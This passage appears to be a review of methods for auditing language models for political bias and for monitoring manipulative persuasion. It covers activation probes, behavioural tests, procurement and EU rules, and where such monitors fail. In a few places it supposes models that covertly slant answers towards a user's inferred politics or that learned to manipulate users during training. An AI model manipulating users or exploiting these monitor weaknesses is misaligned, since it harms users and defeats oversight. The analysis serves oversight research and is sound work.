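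Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that thresholds did not carry over between languages. Working separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, they extracted the direction that separates the model's normal assistant state from its states while playing other characters. This persona is not a standard construct in social science, but the method is the same kind of difference of means. They then compared each direction with the English one. The cosine similarity averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web tended to have lower values.

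Random error explains little of this. Two separate English extractions agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili ones at 0.886, and correcting for that much error would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. Chinese was an exception to the trend, at 0.621 despite its large share of web text. Yoo and colleagues also tested a safety threshold that earlier researchers had set with English data. The model's normal state was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. An intervention meant to correct unusual states would therefore have acted on ordinary behaviour in those 30 languages.

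Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* that earlier steering methods' assumption of a structure shared across languages "fails in practice" for political ideology. They rotate each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible before steering, and report less measured bias in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with little loss of quality. This supports their claim only indirectly, because steering results don't show how well an English probe would have worked on the other languages without rotation. Rotation also can't stretch a scale, so it can't correct a difference in loadings. And it makes English the standard, which may remove a real difference between political cultures along with the error.

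In a related study of morality, *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), a language model translated about 50,000 posts from English to Polish, and the posts kept their original human labels. Classifiers trained separately in each language performed almost equally, with AUROC differences of 0.01 to 0.02. Translation evidently preserves the cues that predict the original annotators' judgements. Skórski did not test a classifier trained in one language on the other, or whether Polish readers would judge the posts the same way.

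A failed transfer can be as hard to interpret as a successful one. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies an English probe for unsafe requests to other languages and treats lower confidence as a sign of separate representations. But a shift in the intercept could also lower confidence, even if the languages shared the same direction. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) also checks whether each probe works in its own language. Across 272 ordered pairs from 17 languages, probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more (a correlation of −0.66). In four languages, however, the probe did no better than chance in the language it was trained on, so it had learned nothing that could transfer.

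### What an overseer elsewhere could rely on

An overseer whose country's language or politics is rare in the training data should first test whether a locally trained probe works at all. The labels can come from local parliamentary votes or expert placements of parties. Votes give less detail where members nearly always follow their party, because a parliament with eight parties then yields only about eight different scores. Name reversal would show how much of the result comes from recognising politicians.

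The overseer could test a borrowed probe with the design used in *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (2023), which classifies sentences by topic in manifestos from more than 50 countries. The design leaves one country out of training and tests on that country. A probe that passed could be used to rank local texts, but using its zero point or a threshold would also require local texts of known position.

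Models seem to contain some information about cultures outside the United States. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared distances between 43 countries in models' activations with distances between the same countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. These correlations are too weak for judging any single country. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered three models along the survey's two main axes. The effect varied widely across four target cultures, and steering along one axis also shifted the models along the other. The two axes are also correlated among people, so the models may have learned a real relationship, but an overseer still could not adjust them independently.

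Testing what a model writes avoids the problem of directions, but the results can still change with the language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and Spanish or French, though some of these models were already close together in English. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found no significant overall difference between English and four other Western languages. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved results by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass, but a model told to be a left-wing libertarian still landed nearer that corner than the opposite one. Large political differences appear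 to hold across languages better than the small ones that often separate commercial models.

Results also depend on the choice of local test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) placed 66 models left of centre with Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters to candidates, but found them more centrist on questions from Swiss referendums. An overseer should therefore prefer questions close to what local users will ask.

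*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides of an issue, with equal approval from each. This approach doesn't require access to activations or a left-right axis, because the sides can be whatever divides a country, including Catalan independence. The study's 7,434 participants all lived in the United States, so the high approval found on both sides of 20 American issues may not recur elsewhere. An overseer in another country would have to recruit local participants, whose judgements would also provide a check on any probe used there.

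## Auditing a model's internals for political bias

An auditor checking a model for political bias must first decide what counts as bias. It could mean that the model represents partisanship, so that a probe on its activations can tell Republican from Democratic text. It could also mean that the model uses this representation when it writes, or that its answers favour a side.

A model can fit some of these definitions without fitting the others. Suppose a user asks for the best arguments for and against gun control. To answer well, a model has to represent which side each argument supports and use that information, but its answer need not favour either side. Proof that a model uses a partisan representation therefore would not show that its answers are slanted. A chatbot can also favour a side without representing partisanship. For example, a filter for violent words might block more questions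 from opponents of immigration because they more often call it an "invasion".

There is no agreed reference point for judging a model's answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that "bias" in statistics means a difference from the truth. Political bias would have to mean a difference from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. They instead measure ideology, the pattern of positions a model expresses when researchers question it repeatedly.

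### One model before and after alignment training

Tam's study of Llama 3.1 8B shows how much an internal score can differ from the model's answers. It compares the base model, which Meta trained only to continue text, with the aligned version. Meta used human judgements of answers to train the aligned version to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

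Both versions received the same 84 prompts. Tam read their partisan scores at layer 18 of 32, using a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe separated the two parties' tweets with an AUROC of 0.935.

The base model's output was often partisan, though it didn't always favour the same party. It included claims that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege". When a prompt mentioned the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the organisation's voice, while the aligned model described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions. When asked about the best way to cook a steak, both models gave similar advice and had almost the same score.

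| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five features for partisan policy content | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The range of scores shrank more than fourfold, from 1.753 in the base model to 0.399 in the aligned model. The base model's range is wide partly because of one prompt, the Heritage Foundation, whose score of 1.253 is almost five standard deviations above the mean. The narrowing doesn't depend on that prompt, since without it the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the aligned model's.

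An auditor who measured neutrality by how close the mean score was to zero would have wrongly rated the base model, which wrote partisan text, as more neutral than the aligned model, which wrote balanced text. The base model averaged 0.101, partly because its high and low scores cancelled out, while the aligned model averaged 0.169.

### Where the score of 0.169 comes from

Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same tweets, Tam split the aligned model's mean score into three parts:

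score = constant + contributions of features + error

0.169 ≈ 0.114 + 0.041 + 0.013

The constant makes up 68% of the score and is the same for every prompt. It comes from a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds whenever it rebuilds activations. A different autoencoder could split the same 0.169 differently, so the constant isn't evidence that the model leans Republican.

Tam explains the constant, 0.114, as the average position of the congressional tweets on the partisan axis. But the published averages are −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets, so the average of all the tweets must lie between those two numbers, and 0.114 is too high. Training adjusts the fixed vector along with the features, so it need not equal the average. The constant may still come from the tweets, but less directly than Tam suggests.

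The features' effects almost cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score towards the Republican end by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push it back by 0.191, leaving a difference of 0.041. The feature for formal, list-like text contributes about 0.03, which Tam reports as 79% of that difference. The tweets that activate this feature most cover subjects from the Afghanistan withdrawal to fentanyl, and 18 of them are Republican and 2 are Democratic.

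The 79% overstates this feature's role because it is a share of what remains after the cancellation. The feature supplies only about 14% of the total push towards the Republican end. Tam shows that the five policy features contribute nothing, but the dozens of other features, most of which the paper leaves unnamed, could still have political content. The balanced answers are better evidence that the score doesn't reflect a Republican lean.

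### Whether training disconnected partisanship from the answers

Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text the model generates. On this view, the model's neutrality is superficial, and the right user could undo it.

The aligned model clearly represents partisanship, since the probe separates tweets by party. It is harder to establish whether training preserved a structure from the base model, because Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. The base model may represent partisanship along a different direction, so the fourfold narrowing shows only that the prompts spread out less along the probe's direction. Training a second probe on the base model and comparing the two directions would address this.

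The comparison also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction tuning, because the versions differ in both. The paper doesn't specify whether the aligned model received the prompts in its chat format. If it did, and Tam read the last token, every score would come from the same closing marker, which could by itself narrow the range of scores. That would also help explain why the aligned model used so few different features.

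Tam tested the connection by steering, adding six directions to the activations at up to four non-zero strengths. The test used 12 prompts and produced 360 completions from each version of the model. With the "anti-Biden rhetoric" feature turned up, the base model's output described federal diversity programmes as "a joke", while the aligned model's description stayed neutral.

Tam also reports that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the aligned model's representations still respond. But the amounts had to be equal. If h is the original activations, d the steering direction, α its strength and w the probe's weights, the change in the score is:

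(h + αd) · w − h · w = α(d · w)

The activations cancel out, so the result would be the same for any model, including one with random activations. Tam notes that the shift depends only on the two directions, but still reports it as a finding.

Only the text can show a difference between the versions, and it suggests one. The evidence consists of example completions, without ratings by readers who didn't know which version or setting produced them. This result also conflicts with Tam's earlier work, in which pushing the aligned model along the whole probe direction changed its text and sometimes reversed its stance. At the highest strength, the whole direction moves the score by 12.00, compared with only 1.46 for the anti-Biden feature. The two policy features may have been too weak, or too far from whatever the aligned model uses.

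An ordinary instruction to respond as a liberal or a conservative also changed which claims Llama 3.1 8B affirmed in tests by Kozlowski and colleagues. "Severed" is therefore too strong. It is more accurate to say that the aligned model's answers don't favor a side unless something in the prompt leads them to.

Users often want one-sided text, such as a speech for a student preparing for a debate. It becomes a problem if the model works out a user's party from the conversation and slants its answers without telling them. Tam warns about this, but the study did not test it, because all the prompts were single unfinished sentences.

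### Questionnaires that force a choice

Tam's balanced completions seem to contradict the many studies that find a left-wing lean in language models. Most of those studies used questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Tam points out that a model that has to choose can't answer that there are good arguments on both sides. The lean may therefore appear only when the format forces the model to choose.

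The test's scoring also means that a few unstable answers can shift a model's economic position noticeably. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs the unpublished scoring formula from 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The same change on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47 points.

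A model that scores near the centre isn't necessarily moderate. A model that picks answers at random, or always picks the first option while the researchers rotate the order, will average zero. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, possibly because they were barely responding to the statements. Asking models to explain their answer before choosing also changed the results.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that a moderate average can also hide extreme positions on individual topics. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 measures from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions, then placed the models on the same scales as real politicians, judges and voters. A model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. Users who ask about one of those topics will get a one-sided answer, whatever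 the model's average.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* has models vote on motions that parliaments have already decided. An auditor can then compare a model's votes with each party's real votes and report which party it most resembles, without first having to define neutrality. However, the method relies on voting, which few users ask a model to do.

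### Judging the answers that users read

The balanced-approval standard of Stray and colleagues applies to open-ended answers. Suppose three answers about gun control receive these approval scores, from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly arguments in favour | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B: one paragraph for each side | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C: a refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 |

C has no gap between the groups, but both prefer B, so the definition rules C out. Neither A nor B is better for everyone, so B counts as the neutral answer because it has the smaller gap.

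The researchers tested this on 20 American issues, using five models' answers to 200 prompts based on Reddit posts. Answers with a paragraph for each side most often came out as neutral. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. Liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's. All the models did worse on emotionally charged questions.

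This is a strong test of whether people with opposing views accept an answer, but it doesn't test whether the answer is true. Stray and colleagues limit that problem by choosing disputes over values, such as whether to support a carbon tax, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing.

Developers mostly use other models as judges. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the test has about 500 questions, with 100 topics each phrased from five political angles. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

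- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show political bias. That figure covers every response, including recipes and code. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses could amount to 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

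Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for and against the same policy. A model passes if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic has since reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

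Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5's grades 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models grade consistently, but two models can share a mistake. They can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

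The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that included directions on political neutrality, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. System prompts can matter a great deal. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users saw several popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many of them more neutral.

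Stray and colleagues criticise developers' tests as proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. They are right that these tests use models to judge answers that human readers could judge. A model can write equally good essays for both sides when asked and still answer an open question in a way that one side prefers. Claude can therefore score about 95% on Anthropic's test while its default answers lean liberal by the standard of balanced approval.

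### How far instructions can move a model

Most of these tests record how a model behaves under one set of instructions. But companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how much such prompts change a model's answers. They gave seven commercial models 12 political personas, from moderate to extreme, and a neutral baseline. Each model answered 70 questionnaire items ten times under each of the 13 conditions, for a total of 63,700 responses.

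The assigned persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues accept that the personas' large share is partly built into the design, because they chose personas that cover the whole political range. They argue that the models' small share is not, since a model that resisted its instructions would have stood out.

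But the small share of variation attributed to models also depends partly on the choice of personas. Suppose differences between models have a variance of 4. If the personas add a variance of 100, models account for 4/104 of the total, or about 4%. If milder personas add only 10, the same differences account for 4/14, or about 29%. An earlier audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording attributed more than 90% of the variation to the model. The new study does show that all seven models shift a lot when system prompts instruct them to.

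It also shows how an auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, a model might start at 70 on an economic scale from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). A left-wing persona moves it to 95, and a right-wing persona moves it to 20. It seems to follow right-wing instructions more readily if the auditor measures how far it moved, which was 50 points to the right and 25 to the left. But it seems to follow left-wing instructions more closely if the auditor measures where it ended, which was 5 points from the left extreme and 20 from the right. The two measures disagree because the model didn't start in the middle. The paper recommends reporting how far a model moves, whether it moves equally in both directions, when stronger instructions stop having an effect, and how often it refuses.

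These differences matter because instructions can change a model's influence on people. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models told to argue for one side shifted voters' attitudes by over 10 percentage points compared with models without that instruction. The researchers detected no persuasive effect from the uninstructed models.

### What American procurement rules require

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructed agencies on how to implement it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires models to be truthful when users seek facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not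 intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

This definition concerns outputs and the developer's intentions, so a model can represent partisanship internally without breaking the rule. Auditors can't learn what a developer intended from activations, though they might from training instructions and system prompts.

Agencies judge compliance mostly from documents. OMB requires them to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. If an agency needs more, it can request system prompts, details of training and the results of bias tests. OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. It also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights,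 which an agency would need to run an internal audit itself.

Contracts must allow an agency to terminate them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. They expire after two years unless OMB extends them. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the two principles to that department's purchasing.

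The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has since retreated from the strictest version. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes a draft contract clause from March that prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and could make a contractor pay the costs of shutting a system down. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. It only requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

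Under the clause, the government can still run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors may also have to provide documentation and testing methods on request. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Anyone designing an automated assessment would have to choose one meaning, and if they used a probe, that choice would be hidden in its training labels.

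### What internal readings could add for each overseer

A regulator enforcing a rule about outputs could use an internal score to decide what to test, but should not treat it as proof of a violation. In Tam's study, the score would have counted against a model that gave balanced answers. If a model's score rose sharply once a user mentioned going to a Republican rally, the regulator would have reason to compare its answers with those it gives to other users. The regulator would also need evidence that the probe isn't responding to format or topic.

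For most buyers, behavioural tests are more useful. An agency can put pairs of opposing requests to the exact product it plans to use, with its own system prompt, and ask people from both sides to judge a sample of the answers. With an open model, it could also compare internal scores before and after its own fine-tuning. If the autoencoder adds the same constant of 0.114 to both, subtracting one score from the other removes it:

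(0.114 + a) − (0.114 + b) = a − b

Here a and b stand for everything else in the two scores. If the probe still works after fine-tuning, the difference shows that something changed, but not which version is closer to neutral.

Developers have the most to gain, because they have every version of the model and can test whether hidden structure predicts later bias. A developer could collect questions that the model answers evenly but that produce different internal scores. It could then ask the same questions in long conversations that reveal the user's politics, and have people from both political sides rate the answers. If the internal scores were better than equally expensive behavioural tests at predicting which answers became slanted, they would give the developer a useful early warning. If not, the developer would do better to spend the money on more conversations.

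## Monitoring for manipulative persuasion

Slanted answers matter more if they change people's minds, and the voter experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests they can. An audit before release may miss this influence, because the influence can build up over many turns and depend on how the user replies. A monitor could look for it during conversations.

Overseers have to decide what counts as manipulation before they can monitor for it, because a monitor that flagged every attempt to persuade would also flag a doctor's advice to stop smoking and a student's practice for a debate.

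### What makes persuasion manipulative

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups.

On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. Read literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This leaves out nagging, which is hard to miss but which many people would call manipulative. A broader definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include dressing up for a job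 interview.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Defenders disagree about whether the belief or emotion must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is emotional blackmail, which needn't involve any false belief.

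A third group of definitions treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, though he isn't convinced he needs it. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it explains only some manipulation, and several define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This combined definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

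The definitions give different results for two ordinary conversations. In one, a doctor shows a smoker pictures of diseased lungs and truthfully warns that smoking could kill him. In the other, a salesman who wants his commission tells a customer that someone with her taste deserves the more expensive car.

| Manipulation is... | The doctor's warning | The salesman's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because the patient can see that she wants to frighten him | Yes, if the customer doesn't notice its effect on her |
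| Any non-rational influence | Yes, if the pictures work through fear and add no information | Yes |
| Trickery | No, if his fear matches the danger | Yes, if he doesn't believe the compliment |
| Pressure | No, unless she makes it awkward to refuse | No, unless he makes it awkward to leave |

Many of these answers depend on facts that a transcript may not contain, such as whether the salesman means what he says.

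### Attempt, success and intent

Overseers also have to decide whether to detect attempts at manipulation, successful manipulation or the intention to manipulate. A salesman can flatter a customer who leaves without buying, so the attempt fails. A sincere compliment can lead to a sale that the customer regrets, although nobody meant to manipulate her.

Each of these needs its own evidence:

- For attempts, annotators can label the tactics in a conversation.
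- For success, researchers need a control group.
- For intent, they need evidence about the speaker, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or the activations of the model that wrote the messages.

Most research on the persuasiveness of AI systems measures whether they succeed in persuading people. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models persuaded people about as well as humans did. Aldahoul and colleagues detected an effect on voters only when the models were instructed to argue for one side.

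These results don't show that the models manipulated anyone, since a good argument can also shift attitudes. But the voter experiment suggests that an overseer who can read the system prompt should first look there for an instruction to persuade, which takes less work than trying to infer one from activations.

### The legal definition and a developer's threshold

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. Its first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament later had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

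1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

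A system's techniques can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters rewarded them. The ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

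The Act combines parts of all three philosophical accounts. It covers influence that people don't notice and false information that misleads them. *Recital 29* in the European Commission's edition of the Act adds techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, which resembles the pressure account. Because the Act requires significant harm, it excludes many everyday cases.

A medical chatbot that gave the doctor's warning would probably be legal, because the warning helps the patient make an informed decision and the recital protects lawful medical treatment. A chatbot that flattered a customer into buying a slightly better car would probably also be legal, because the harm is small. It might be illegal for a chatbot to target people who were desperate for approval and talk them into ruinous loans.

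The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotion while explaining what the system is for and how it works. A monitor that saw only an emotional message couldn't determine whether the company had given that explanation elsewhere. The guidelines aren't binding, and regulators have to assess each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

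Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. Under the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if those changes are reasonably likely to add to harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and treats this as a risk of misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate others.

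The EU ban can apply to a system because of the techniques it uses on particular people. DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model can do, so no single conversation could show that a model had reached it. The threshold also has no test for distinguishing manipulative methods from honest ones. A model that changed many people's minds with accurate arguments might therefore come close to the threshold without breaking EU law. One monitor could hardly serve both the ban and the threshold unless its designers said which definition its score was meant to measure.

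### Probes for persuasion in Llama 3.2

Jaipersaud and colleagues come closest to building such a monitor. They trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to predict whether one person in a conversation persuaded the other, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each category.

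The researchers tested the probes on two collections. DailyPersuasion contains short conversations between GPT-based characters, for example about volunteering at a food bank. PersuasionForGood contains longer conversations in which one person asks another to donate part of their study payment to Save the Children. After each turn, the researchers used the probes to score the conversation so far.

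In DailyPersuasion, the probe for successful persuasion reached a perfect AUROC on the second-to-last turn. In PersuasionForGood, it did best around turns 8, 10 and 12. Listeners typically announce their decisions around these turns, so the probe may mainly detect that someone has agreed. Deleting words such as "No" and "Not" also changed its scores substantially, which fits this explanation. A monitor that detects agreement could help researchers find the decisive moment in thousands of old transcripts, but it would work too late to protect the user during a conversation.

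The charity data has two other weaknesses. First, both collections contain mostly successful persuasion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. A probe could do well partly by telling GPT's writing from human writing, as a sparse autoencoder feature did earlier by responding to full stops. Second, some donors needed no persuading. One offered to donate in their first reply, before the persuader had given a reason.

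Success is also the wrong label for detecting manipulation. In one conversation that Jaipersaud and colleagues reproduce, the persuader asks, "You can't even donate 0–2 dollars for other kids?" He later claims that one of the children is his own and that the charity spends all of its money on helping children. The listener sees through this and donates nothing. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but the conversation counts as a failure, so an accurate probe for success should score it lower than a polite, honest appeal that raised a dollar.

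### Results against prompting, and doubtful labels

Prompting Llama itself to judge whether persuasion had succeeded gave nearly the same peak accuracy as the probe, at about the same turns. No method was best on every personality trait.

The probes were much faster, but that comparison assumes the activations already exist, as they do when a company monitors its own chatbot. If Llama has to process another model's conversations, that takes extra computation, though a single pass over each conversation is enough for all the probes.

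Jaipersaud and colleagues report that probes beat prompting at identifying persuasion strategies. This result depends on labels that people and models often disagree about. When the researchers compared GPT-4's strategy labels with those of one human annotator, Cohen's kappa was only 0.33. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

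A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.33 means that the two agreed on about 60% of the labels.

Because of this, the researchers compared the strategy probe with GPT-4.1-Nano, another language model, rather than with human labels. They averaged the predictions over many conversations at each turn, and the probe's averages were closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than those from prompting Llama. But matching averages don't show that the probe labelled individual conversations correctly. If GPT-4.1-Nano labelled 50 conversations as emotional and 50 as based on credibility, a probe that swapped every label would still match the averages perfectly, because it would also have 50 of each. An overseer who wanted to act on a particular conversation would need a test on individual labels.

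The scores for single conversations show more specific mistakes. In one, the listener refuses with "I just can't see doing that", and the probability of persuasion falls sharply, as it should. It then rises in the last two turns, when the speakers wish each other a good day. The researchers conclude that the probe scores friendliness as persuasion. In a service where most conversations end politely, that mistake could affect a large share of the scores.

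In another conversation, a listener asks for more information about the charity, and the agreeableness probe gives a much lower score. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the request as resistance. The listener later donated 50 cents. This error would matter in a monitor for manipulation, since asking questions is often a sign that someone is still thinking for themselves.

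The personality probes did have one promising use. In turns 3 to 5, low agreeableness or high neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) identified many of the listeners who would refuse, with few false alarms. But the researchers warn that personality scores can also help a persuader choose which tactic to use on whom. A company that built such a monitor to protect vulnerable users would have to keep the scores away from its chatbot and marketing department.

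### Why these probes cannot detect intent

Jaipersaud and colleagues probed Llama as it read conversations written by GPT models and people, so its activations contain a reader's interpretation of the text and can't contain anything about the writer that the text doesn't reveal. If one salesman sincerely told a customer that a car was safe, and another used the same words while believing it was dangerous, Llama would receive the same input both times. The probe would therefore give both the same score, however accurate it was.

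The researchers chose existing conversations for convenience, but they expect probes to be more useful on a model that is doing the persuading. Its activations could contain information missing from its messages, such as whether it represents a claim as false. Training a probe to find intent would still be difficult. If researchers told a model to manipulate users in half of the conversations, the probe might learn to detect the instruction. It could then miss a model that had learned to manipulate users in training without being told to.

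A good way to test a probe for manipulative persuasion would be to reward one copy of a model for closing sales and another for giving customers accurate advice, then give both the same neutral instructions. Researchers would train the probe on other models and check whether it could tell these two apart when both wrote the same sentence.

Later work has also probed models that are being persuaded. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines four open models that answered questions correctly until someone argued for another option. The probes read one layer of each model and learned to distinguish the correct option from the one the argument promoted. All the arguments about a given question stayed in the same data split, so the probes couldn't succeed by remembering the question. This work could help researchers study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user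 is wrong, but it doesn't help detect a model that is manipulating a person.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts more weight on how well probes transfer to new data than on their accuracy on familiar data, because earlier probes for truth had failed on something as simple as negated statements. Probes for manipulation need an equally strict test. A probe trained on charity appeals should have to detect manipulation in sales and medical advice without flagging honest appeals in those fields.

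### When most alarms are false

Even a monitor that reads the right construct can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. A monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. The share of correct alarms is therefore:

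95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

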